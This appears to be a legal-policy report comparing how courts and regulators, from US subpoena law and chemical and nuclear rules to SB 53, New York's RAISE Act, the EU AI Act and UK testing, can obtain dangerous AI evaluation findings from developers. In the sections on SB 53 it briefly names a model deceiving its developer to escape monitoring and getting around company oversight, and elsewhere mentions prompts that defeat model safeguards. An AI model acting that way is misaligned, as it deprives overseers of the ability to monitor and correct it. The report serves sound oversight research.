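Jefferson, Nixon and the CIA all claimed secrecy on behalf of a government. A private company has neither executive privilege nor the state secrets privilege, so it has to rely on ordinary law unless the government itself claims secrecy. Companies have held dangerous information for decades, and the regulators of chemical plants and nuclear reactors have needed to read it.

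### Resisting a regulator's demand

A regulator can often demand documents with an administrative subpoena, which it issues without going to a judge. Federal agencies had about 335 separate powers to issue these subpoenas in 2002, according to a Justice Department count cited in the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). If a company refuses to comply, the agency normally has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the company can raise its objections there.

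Courts judge such demands by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). An appeals court had ordered twenty salt producers to stop certain pricing and marketing practices. More than four years after the producers reported complying, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, ordered them to file detailed new reports. Morton and one other company refused. They argued that the commission had no power to demand the reports, rather than objecting to any particular question.

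Justice Robert Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the commission was on a fishing expedition but still ruled in its favor. He compared an agency to a grand jury, which can investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. An agency's demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

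Agencies pass this test easily. Jaworski had to show a specific need for Nixon's tapes, whereas a regulator only has to show that a document is relevant to something it may investigate. Danger is also not part of the test, but Jackson added, quoting an earlier case, that the disclosure must not be "unreasonable". A company could argue that it is unreasonable to require it to send a dangerous file to an office that cannot keep the file secure. A judge who agreed would probably change how the company delivered the file rather than excuse the company from delivering it.

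Jackson expected companies to bargain with the agency before going to court. One of the salt companies had warned that the commission might next require carmakers to file automobiles with their reports. Jackson replied that the commission's powers stopped well short of that, and that a company with a real complaint should ask the agency to modify its order, which neither salt company had done. If the agency refused, the company would at least have a record of its grievance to show a judge.

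The companies faced a penalty of $100 a day for holding out. They feared the government might let penalties build up while avoiding a court test, a problem Jackson left for another case. *Patel* dealt with a harsher version of this problem. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest records to any police officer on demand. If an operator refused, police could arrest him on the spot, and he faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

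The U.S. Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. Justice Sotomayor wrote that an administrative law judge, a hearing officer who works within an agency, could do the review. She expected few hotels to object and stressed that the ruling was narrow. Police could still get the records in an emergency or with a warrant, even one issued without first hearing from the hotel.

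A looser rule applies to "closely regulated" industries, of which the justices had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Sotomayor refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one "poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A frontier AI developer might have more difficulty making that argument, although its industry lacks the long history of government oversight that the exception assumes.

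A court can therefore already review a company's refusal to give a regulator a document, usually before the company is penalized for refusing. But the company has no general privilege to withhold a document on the ground that its contents are dangerous.

### Trade secrets in the judge's chambers

The closest thing a company has is a trade secret privilege. Section 1060 of the California Evidence Code (FindLaw) lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it, as long as refusing will not "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice".

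Under section 915, a California judge generally may not demand to see material to decide whether it is privileged. Trade secrets are one of the exceptions. According to FindLaw's text, a court that cannot rule any other way may require the owner to disclose the secret in chambers. The only others who may attend are the person entitled to claim the privilege and anyone that person allows. If the judge upholds the claim, nobody, including the judge, may ever reveal the information without permission.

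Hay offered Marshall something similar in September 1807. The weakness of this procedure is that the party seeking the information, which might be a regulator, has no right to be present, so the judge learns about the secret only from its owner. The judge also has to decide whether the material is a trade secret, which is a commercial question, before asking whether withholding it would be unjust. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards could be very dangerous but worth nothing to a competitor, in which case the privilege would not fit it well.

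Legislatures have often avoided these arguments by requiring companies to report the information and restricting what officials may do with it afterwards.

### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

Under the Clean Air Act, companies that handle large amounts of hazardous chemicals must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. Part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, describes the worst release that could happen and the area it could harm. People living nearby have an interest in this information, but it could also help a terrorist choose a target. By 1999, Congress was alarmed that the analyses might be put on the Internet as a searchable national collection.

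The U.S. Congress, in the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), still required companies to give the EPA their worst-case analyses but put restrictions on the people who received them. State and local officials could have the data for their official work, and approved researchers could have it, including plant names, if they did not pass it on. The Freedom of Information Act no longer applied to the analyses. An official who wilfully released the data without authority faced a fine for each plant, up to $1 million a year, but not prison. Companies could still publish their own analyses, and officials could then discuss those analyses too.

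Congress left the details of public access to the president. He had to assess how far posting the data online would increase the risk of terrorism, and how far public knowledge would encourage companies to prevent accidents. He then had to write rules that "in the opinion of the President" would minimise both dangers. This resembled the discretion Jefferson claimed over disclosure in the Burr case, except that Congress had told the president what to weigh.

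EPA's fact sheet *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000) reports that the government found both effects were real. The rule it describes, which EPA and the Justice Department issued that August, provided for at least 50 federal reading rooms. Each month, a visitor with photo identification could read the analyses for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, as well as those for local plants, and take handwritten notes but not copies. The less sensitive parts of the plans went on the Internet.

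The EPA also set up a service that told people whether an address might fall within any plant's danger zone. It gave them the fact that mattered most to them without the analysis behind it, much as a substitution does in a criminal trial.

The restrictions covered the plan's worst-case sections and the EPA's database, but not every fact in them, so local officials could give residents the same figures in another form. This makes some sense, because one plant's figures are useful to its neighbours, while a national list that can be sorted by the number of people at risk would mainly help an attacker choose a target.

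It is hard to say how well the compromise worked, because the government's findings were forecasts, and when an attack doesn't happen, there is no record of what prevented it. The statute does show that a legislature can treat a danger as serious without letting a company keep information about it from its regulator.

### A nuclear plant's security plan

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American nuclear power plants, and members of the public can challenge a licence before its hearing boards. In the late 1970s a local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, challenged Pacific Gas and Electric's plan to protect its Diablo Canyon plant in California from sabotage. The NRC could read the plan, and the question was whether the group could read it too.

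At first the group could not. Its expert witness died in an accident, and after other setbacks a licensing board ruled that the group had defaulted. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the utility and the agency's staff still urged the board to examine the plant's security. The board inspected the site, heard evidence in private without the group, and accepted the security plan. In 1980 an appeal board within the NRC started the review over.

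That April the appeal board ordered the utility to show a "sanitized" version of the plan, under a protective order, to the group's lawyers and to an expert if the board approved one. The utility objected that it was safest to let as few people as possible see the plan, and that it had no assurance that one of the lawyers would keep his word. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected these objections in *Memorandum and Order, CLI-80-24* (1980). The commissioners said the lawyer had promised to obey the protective order and would risk his licence to practise if he broke it. Commissioner Peter Bradford pointed out that the utility's own employees faced no NRC penalty for revealing the plan.

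The commissioners sided with the group on one point. The secrecy undertaking would have stopped the group's lawyers from publicly discussing security information even if they had learned it elsewhere, which the commissioners thought violated the First Amendment. The lawyers still could not use what they had read to confirm or deny outside reports, because people treat a rumour sceptically until somebody known to have read the plan repeats it. The appeal board gave this reason in its July order, which Fitzgerald (1980) sent to the commissioners in *ALAB-600 (In the Matter of Pacific Gas and Electric)*. Justice Breyer relied on much the same idea in *Zubaydah*.

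The lawyers could use the material only at a San Francisco office that the utility supplied, and they had to lock it in a safe there. They could have one secretary, after giving the utility a summary of that person's background. They had to keep a record of every document and return everything at the end.

The board also planned for disputes about the deleted passages. The group would have to identify each passage it wanted by chapter and page and say why it was relevant. The utility and the NRC's staff would then have to describe the passage without revealing its exact content and explain precisely how someone could use it to defeat the plant's security. They would have to include an expert's sworn statement, and the group's expert could reply. The board took the idea from *Vaughn v. Rosen* and admitted that the process was still "necessarily distorted by the movant's ignorance of the withheld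 information". But the board asked for much more than the "plausible" explanation that satisfies many judges in freedom of information cases.

W. Reed Johnson, one of the board's three members, suggested a simpler method. An expert from each side would read the withheld passages and advise the board in private, without lawyers present. The experts would have to surrender any notes about the plan, and the board's decision would be final. The parties had to agree to this method first.

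The appeal board ruled in September 1981, but the public could not read its decision. Harold Denton, the NRC official responsible for reactor licences, described some of the consequences in a memorandum (Denton (1981), in *Documentation of Security Findings Regarding Operation of Diablo Canyon 1*). The licence now required a larger minimum number of armed responders, and all guards had to meet a newer training standard by January 1982. The utility already employed enough armed responders to comply. Still, the security plan that the first board had accepted after a hearing without the opponents was strengthened after a second round that was open to them. This is some evidence that including opponents improves a review, although a more senior panel considering the plan anew might have required more guards anyway.

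In 1982 lawyers for a Long Island utility asked to read the parts of the secret ruling about what sort of attack a plant must withstand and how many armed responders it needs. Suffolk County, the other party in that case, agreed and asked that the security experts see them too. Both sides wanted to know how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had interpreted its own rules, which is normally public. The NRC's *Order, CLI-82-17* (1982) gave Diablo Canyon's owner a chance to respond. The agency published an edited version of the findings that year, according to a later NRC decision. It also found that two sentences of the restricted ruling contained classified information, and decided that it could delete them without harming anyone's case.

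Later challengers had mixed success getting access. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League objected when Duke Energy sought exemptions from some security rules for a test of plutonium-based fuel at its Catawba plant in South Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order, CLI-05-14* (2005) notes that the full decision on the exemptions is not public. SecurityInfoWatch's *Fight over Duke Energy Fuel Test Pits Security, Disclosure* reported that the hearing was closed even to Louis Zeller, a League official, who complained that some of the secrecy was only "in the interest of withholding information". Duke replied that the League had received extraordinary access.

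Mothers for Peace returned to challenge the storage of spent fuel at Diablo Canyon, and asked to see sensitive documents in a closed hearing. The NRC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011 because it was not arbitrary or unlawful, according to ELR's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). In nuclear licensing, the regulator's own tribunal therefore decides who else may read a security plan, and the courts give its decisions considerable deference.

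### Secrecy claims for industrial chemicals

Chemical manufacturers usually ask for secrecy to protect their business rather than the public. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, they give the EPA information about the chemicals they make and can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential. For decades they seldom had to defend these requests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. The EPA said it lacked the resources to challenge many of the claims.

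Congress amended the Act in June 2016. A company must now justify most confidentiality claims when it makes them, except those covering certain kinds of information, such as manufacturing processes and customers' names. The EPA has to review nearly all claims to keep a marketed chemical's identity secret and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justifying, generally within 90 days. Most approvals expire after ten years unless the company justifies the claim again. Companies generally cannot keep the findings of health and safety studies from the public, though they can protect details of how they make the chemical.

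EPA officials who need the information can see all of it, even if the company claims it is confidential. States can get confidential data if they agree to protect it, and so can doctors treating someone who may have been exposed. If the EPA rejects a confidentiality claim, it must normally give the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information, and a federal judge becomes involved only if the company sues to stop the release.

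An environmental group brought an early challenge to the EPA's rules for justifying confidentiality claims about chemical identities, which left out whether a competitor could work out the identity by analysing the product. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could not ignore that question, because an identity that anyone can discover in a laboratory has a weak claim to being a trade secret. The Act's ten-year limit would also suit many public-safety claims, since technical information often becomes easier to find.

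### The 2024 intrusion

Regulators can fail to protect the information they collect. Under a separate programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists, companies sent security information to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) through an online system, the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. Hackers broke into that system in January 2024.

The intruder used flaws in a remote-access device made by Ivanti and installed software on it that could run commands. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder may have gained access to surveys of the chemicals each plant held, assessments of its weaknesses, and its security plan. The system also held personal details that companies had submitted so the government could check workers for terrorist links.

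CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. It had encrypted everything in the system, and said that the intruder's type of access would not have revealed the keys. But the official notice to Congress, which Senator Chuck Grassley attached to a letter to CISA (Grassley (2025)), stated that the system held the details of 506,191 people and copies of the encryption keys. Because the system was "antiquated" and gave investigators limited visibility, CISA could not rule out access or theft with high confidence. Three months after the intrusion, it had not identified the intruder.

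A lack of evidence means less when the system kept poor records of what happened. Even so, we know only that the information was exposed and may have been stolen, and nobody has shown that an attacker read any security plan. The notice also said that much of the information, apart from the personal details, might already have been publicly available.

On January 19, four days before the intrusion began, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in the same Ivanti products. Its director told Grassley that CISA had quickly followed its own instructions. The chemical-security programme had lapsed the previous July, when Congress failed to renew it, but the files were still in the system.

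If a regulator asked a company to upload something dangerous, the company could fairly cite this episode to object to the upload, but not to refuse to let officials read the material at all. At Diablo Canyon, the opponents' lawyers had to go to the utility's office to read the plan. A regulator worried about the security of its own computers could likewise send staff to read the material at the company's office.

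## What the law requires frontier developers to disclose

Chemical companies have to give the EPA their worst-case analyses in full, and the law limits who else may read them. California and New York instead require frontier AI developers to publish documents, which the developers may redact, and to send the state only incident reports and short summaries of one kind of risk. The European Union's rules for AI are closer to the chemical rules, while the US federal government and the UK depend mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation.

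### California's published documents

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them and uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as the report. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that count, such as a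 model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

A summary of results for a model like Mythos 5.1 would presumably have to include Anthropic's judgments about CB-1 and CB-2, and perhaps the main scores. SB 53 does not require developers to disclose the test tasks or the elicitation method. A developer can therefore leave out these riskier details without redacting anything, and so without explaining why.

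A developer may redact a published document only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The explanations that California's SB 53 requires for redactions are a little like a Vaughn index, but no official has to check them, and a developer can shorten an explanation if it would reveal too much. SB 53 also does not require a senior officer of the company to read the redacted passages and vouch for the redactions, as Marshall and *Reynolds* required of the government, so an employee far below the chief executive could decide what public safety requires.

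### What California receives in confidence

Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These risks include a model getting around the company's oversight. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

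All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The standard report gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use.

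Most kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An alarming score on a virology test does not count as an incident, and it belongs in the quarterly summary only if the danger comes from the company's own use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services may receive only published information on whether a model could help a member of the public make a weapon.

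The redaction clause applies "when a frontier developer publishes documents", so it does not permit a developer to withhold anything from the quarterly summaries and incident reports, which go to the state unpublished. But the developer decides what to put in each summary, and SB 53 does not specify how detailed it must be. The main check is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban would probably cover a summary that deliberately hid a bad result, but not one that was merely vague.

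SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the material the state receives. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries, incident reports and employee reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to public safety and national security. A developer therefore has little reason to fear that a records request will expose what it submits, although it might still worry about hackers.

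### How the attorney general could get an original

SB 53 has no clause entitling the attorney general to see the unredacted version of a published document. Developers must keep that version for five years, which makes little sense unless someone might ask for it, but the California Legislature did not specify who.

The attorney general could ask the developer for the documents. If it refused, he could use the state's general investigative powers. California's Government Code lets the head of a state department subpoena documents relevant to an investigation and ask a superior court to enforce the subpoena, much as federal agencies do.

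The attorney general could also sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which no one else can do. A large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since every redaction has to be necessary, a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. The attorney general could demand the original during discovery, and the court would have to decide whether public safety required the redaction, which a judge could hardly do without reading the passage. But this review would happen only after the model was on the market, and only if the attorney general already had grounds for suspicion.

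SB 53's penalties cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework, but the list does not mention failing to keep an unredacted original. A developer might therefore face no separate penalty under the law for destroying the original.

Regulators could also learn of withheld findings from employees. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them, by contract or otherwise, from giving information to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have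 acted the same way anyway. Someone who had worked on a biology evaluation could therefore tell the attorney general what a redacted passage contained, and the attorney general would then know what to subpoena. The only similar help Burr's lawyers had was Martin's leak.

An earlier draft would have required developers to report incidents to the attorney general, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). From 2030, it would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, and the auditor would have sent the attorney general a summary within 30 days. Lawmakers removed the audit and redirected the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. An auditor would have had good reason to read the unredacted documents, but the final law doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check compliance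 with the protocols.

SB 53 also does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a developer tested a model with a federal agency under a contract that forbade disclosing the results, it could argue that it did not have to disclose them to California. This argument has a clearer basis in the statute's text than any other for withholding a result from the state, and it does not depend on whether the result is dangerous.

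### New York's first and final versions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She wrote in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

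California left open whether state officials could read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, but the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have allowed it. The developer would have published a redacted protocol, and the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services could have read the unredacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes an annual independent third-party audit. The developer would have published the auditor's summary with appropriate redactions and sent it to the division.

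The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed all of this and replaced it with wording that mostly follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds, published framework, transparency report, grounds for redaction and five-year retention rule. It drops the provision giving officials the unredacted protocol. It also drops the audits and whistleblower protections, as MultiState notes, so New York's law lacks the route by which an employee in California could alert the attorney general.

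The first version would have covered only the safety protocol, which describes how a company tests, and would not necessarily have given officials the tasks or transcripts from a particular biology evaluation. But it did establish that companies could not cite danger to the public as a reason to withhold a document from the state's lawyers, and the final version does not address that.

A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will receive the confidential reports. In some respects, the office will be stronger than its Californian counterpart. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of concluding, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has happened. They must also send internal-use summaries every three months unless the office agrees to another schedule. A large developer faces a penalty of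 up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

The office can also write rules. According to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), these may include additional reporting or publication requirements "to facilitate safety and transparency". The office might use that power to require unredacted transparency reports. A developer could object that the legislature had considered such access and removed it. That argument would be serious but perhaps not decisive, because the legislature also let the office require more.

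The office has a second, weaker source of leverage in the disclosure statement that a large developer must file to operate a frontier model in New York. The statement has to contain "all the information required by the office". But the statute lists only routine details, such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so a court would probably not let the office use the form to demand virology transcripts.

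Otherwise, New York's attorney general is in much the same position as California's. She can sue over a document that does not comply and seek the original in discovery. She also has a general power to subpoena records when investigating repeated or persistent illegality in business.

The final text exempts internal-use summaries submitted under section 1421 from New York's freedom of information law, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. The drafters seem to have copied the exemption from California's law, where it cites the correct section, and then moved the duty without updating the reference. A judge would probably read the exemption as the legislature evidently meant it. New York also has a separate exemption for trade secrets, and another clause protects any report that the office passes to another agency. Still, a developer submitting a sensitive summary would prefer not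 to rely on a judge to correct the error.

### The European Union's power to ask

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the American states use. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

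Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can require access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code.

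A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The AI Act does not list danger to the public or trade secrecy as a reason to refuse a request. Article 78 addresses both concerns by requiring the Commission, and anyone else who handles the material, to keep it confidential and to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

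Under these rules, a developer can argue mostly about the extent and handling of a request. It might say, for example, that the Commission doesn't need a working prompt that defeats the model's safeguards to check whether a biology evaluation was adequate. That is reasonable, and the Commission could instead ask for a description of the prompt or send an expert to see it used. The developer would find it harder to argue that the Commission should not learn the evaluation's results at all.

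### The Code of Practice and redaction

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, while other companies must show this another way.

The Code requires much more disclosure than the American state laws do. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the AI Office a Model Report that explains how it ran its evaluations, which tests and tasks they involved, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's best performance. The report must also include at least five random samples of the inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. All four parts of a result should therefore reach the regulator in some form, although five samples are far less than a complete test set.

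Under the Code, the public may get only a summary of the framework and the Model Report, and the signatory can remove anything that would undermine its safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Office gets both documents unredacted, except where national security laws that apply to the signatory require redactions to the Model Report. A signatory can't redact the AI Office's copies just because it thinks a passage is too dangerous.

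The national security exception could matter a lot to American companies. If a US agency classified the results of a joint test, the developer could not lawfully send them to Brussels, and the AI Office could not easily check whether the classification was justified. The exception is narrower than California's grounds for redacting published documents, because a law has to require the secrecy. But it leaves the decision to a foreign government, which has its own reasons for secrecy and does not answer to the Commission.

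### Which court would hear a European dispute

A developer fined by the Commission could challenge the decision at the General Court in Luxembourg, then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The EU courts have unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase them. It is less clear whether a developer could challenge a request for information before the Commission fined it for refusing. The General Court hears challenges only to acts with binding legal effects, so the developer would have to argue that a request backed by such a large fine has such effects.

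The General Court's rules allow a form of private review. The court can order a party to produce a document, read it, and decide whether it is relevant and confidential with respect to the other side. If so, it weighs that confidentiality against the right to effective judicial protection, and can order full disclosure, a non-confidential version or a summary. As a rule, though, it may not base its judgment on material the other side has not seen, so a developer would find it difficult to win by showing the judges a dangerous document and keeping it from the Commission. A separate procedure allows more secrecy where the security of the EU or its member states is at stake, but a developer would probably need a government's support to use it.

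The Commission's enforcement powers are only four months old, so nobody knows how the courts will treat a developer that refuses to disclose a finding because disclosure would be dangerous. The EU's written rules, however, go further than those of the American states towards settling who decides whether a finding can be withheld. The developer can dispute how much the Commission needs and how safely it will keep the material, but the Commission normally gets to read the finding.

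### Voluntary testing in the United States

The US federal government briefly required disclosure. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law about industrial mobilisation, to make developers report the results of safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

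Only voluntary testing remains. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Its name may have changed again since then. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, an October 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence among the technical authorities the UK institute had worked with.

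A developer can decline to share something under a voluntary arrangement without claiming that it is dangerous, so a judge has no such claim to review. Secrecy raises harder questions when the agency does its own testing, because the agency may classify what it finds. The government could then assert the state secrets privilege in court, even if the developer was willing to disclose the result.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make testing compulsory for developers of the most advanced AI systems. The Department of Energy, which already handles nuclear weapons secrets, would run the testing programme. On request, developers would have to supply material such as code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that refused could not release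 its system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other federal proposals would remove state requirements. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for federal legislation to override many of those laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the RAISE Act as in tension with that effort.

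An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pre-empt the state laws, or a court would have to find that they violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act were invalidated or pre-empted and Congress did not replace them, American developers would have no general legal duty to disclose the results of dangerous-capability evaluations to a regulator. Federal agencies could still subpoena particular results under their existing powers, for instance while investigating whether a company had deceived its customers.

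### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since 2023 and has probably examined more of them than any other government body outside the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and warn that its access has been under threat. The institute wrote in October that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers and preferred to help industry develop best practice.

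An institute that tests a model itself can produce results that the developer cannot redact. For a fair measurement, it may still need the developer to supply a helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A company that supplied only the public version could therefore conceal a good deal about the model's capabilities even if it withheld no documents.

On November 18, 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called for legislation. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagreed about safety. The report identified ten gaps in British law and made recommendations on each. Five of the gaps concern information: the lack of statutory powers to access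 models, of independent checks on developers' safety claims, of safety evidence before release, of mandatory incident reporting, and of adequate protection for whistleblowers.

The other gaps mainly concern what the government could do with the information. The committee wanted definitions of acceptable risk, controls on how companies train and use models internally, powers to restrict or halt a release, stronger safeguards for irreversible model releases, and better rules on liability.

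The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought one law would not be enough. It proposed targeted legislation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety. It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. It argued that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what level of risk is acceptable.

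That last principle weighs against leaving the decision to developers, but it does not settle what should happen when a developer tells an official that a test result is too dangerous to send. If Parliament created a power to demand access, it would have to decide whether danger could ever excuse a refusal and who would rule on the excuse. English judges would be a natural choice because they have been able to read disputed government documents in private since *Conway v Rimmer*. But Lord Reid's qualification would apply with some force, because judicial experience is little help in judging how dangerous a virology protocol is.

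Enforcement would also be difficult. The committee noted that most companies developing the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might decide not to sell it there, and the institute would lose the voluntary access it now has.

### The regimes side by side

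The table shows the law as of December 2026. The third column lists the grounds for withholding material from the regulator, which are narrower than the grounds for redacting what the public reads.

| Regime | What the regulator receives | Grounds for withholding it from the regulator | Who reviews a refusal | Can a judge inspect privately? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Summaries of internal-use risk and incident reports; otherwise the published documents | None for the required reports, unless federal law or a federal contract overrides SB 53; no express right to unredacted originals | The attorney general, then a state court | Yes for trade secrets; probably for public-safety claims, in a dispute over a subpoena or discovery |
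| New York (RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports due sooner; the office may add requirements by rule | None for the required reports; no express right to unredacted originals | The Department of Financial Services office or the attorney general, then a state court | Probably, under the courts' general powers over subpoenas and discovery |
| European Union | Information and model access on request; from Code signatories, a full Model Report | Under the Code, only redactions that national security laws require; under the AI Act, arguments that a request exceeds what is strictly necessary | The Commission, then the General Court and Court of Justice | Yes, but the court normally cannot rely on material the Commission has not seen |
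| United States (federal) | Whatever a developer agrees to share | Any reason or none | Nobody, unless an agency uses a separate legal power | Only if a dispute reaches court under another law |
| United Kingdom | Whatever a developer agrees to share | Any reason or none | Nobody | Only if a dispute reaches court under another law |

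## What was withheld in 2026 and who could check it

The disclosure laws don't cover most of what frontier developers know about their models, so the disputes of 2026 were mainly about information that companies could legally withhold. A government testing institute, a nonprofit evaluator and a committee of MPs all asked for some of it, and the evaluator got by far the most.

### New models and the British testers

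In early September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute had usually tested such models before release, but it reportedly did not receive these.

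*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites Politico's sources as saying that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share the models with the British until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to ITPro, Kelly's publication, when the article appeared.

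The official's account is a little hard to reconcile with the institute's record of testing models before release, though perhaps the Americans had always gone first and were slower this time. The official's objection was about which government should see an American product first, not about public safety or trade secrecy. The official did not suggest that British testers would leak or misuse anything.

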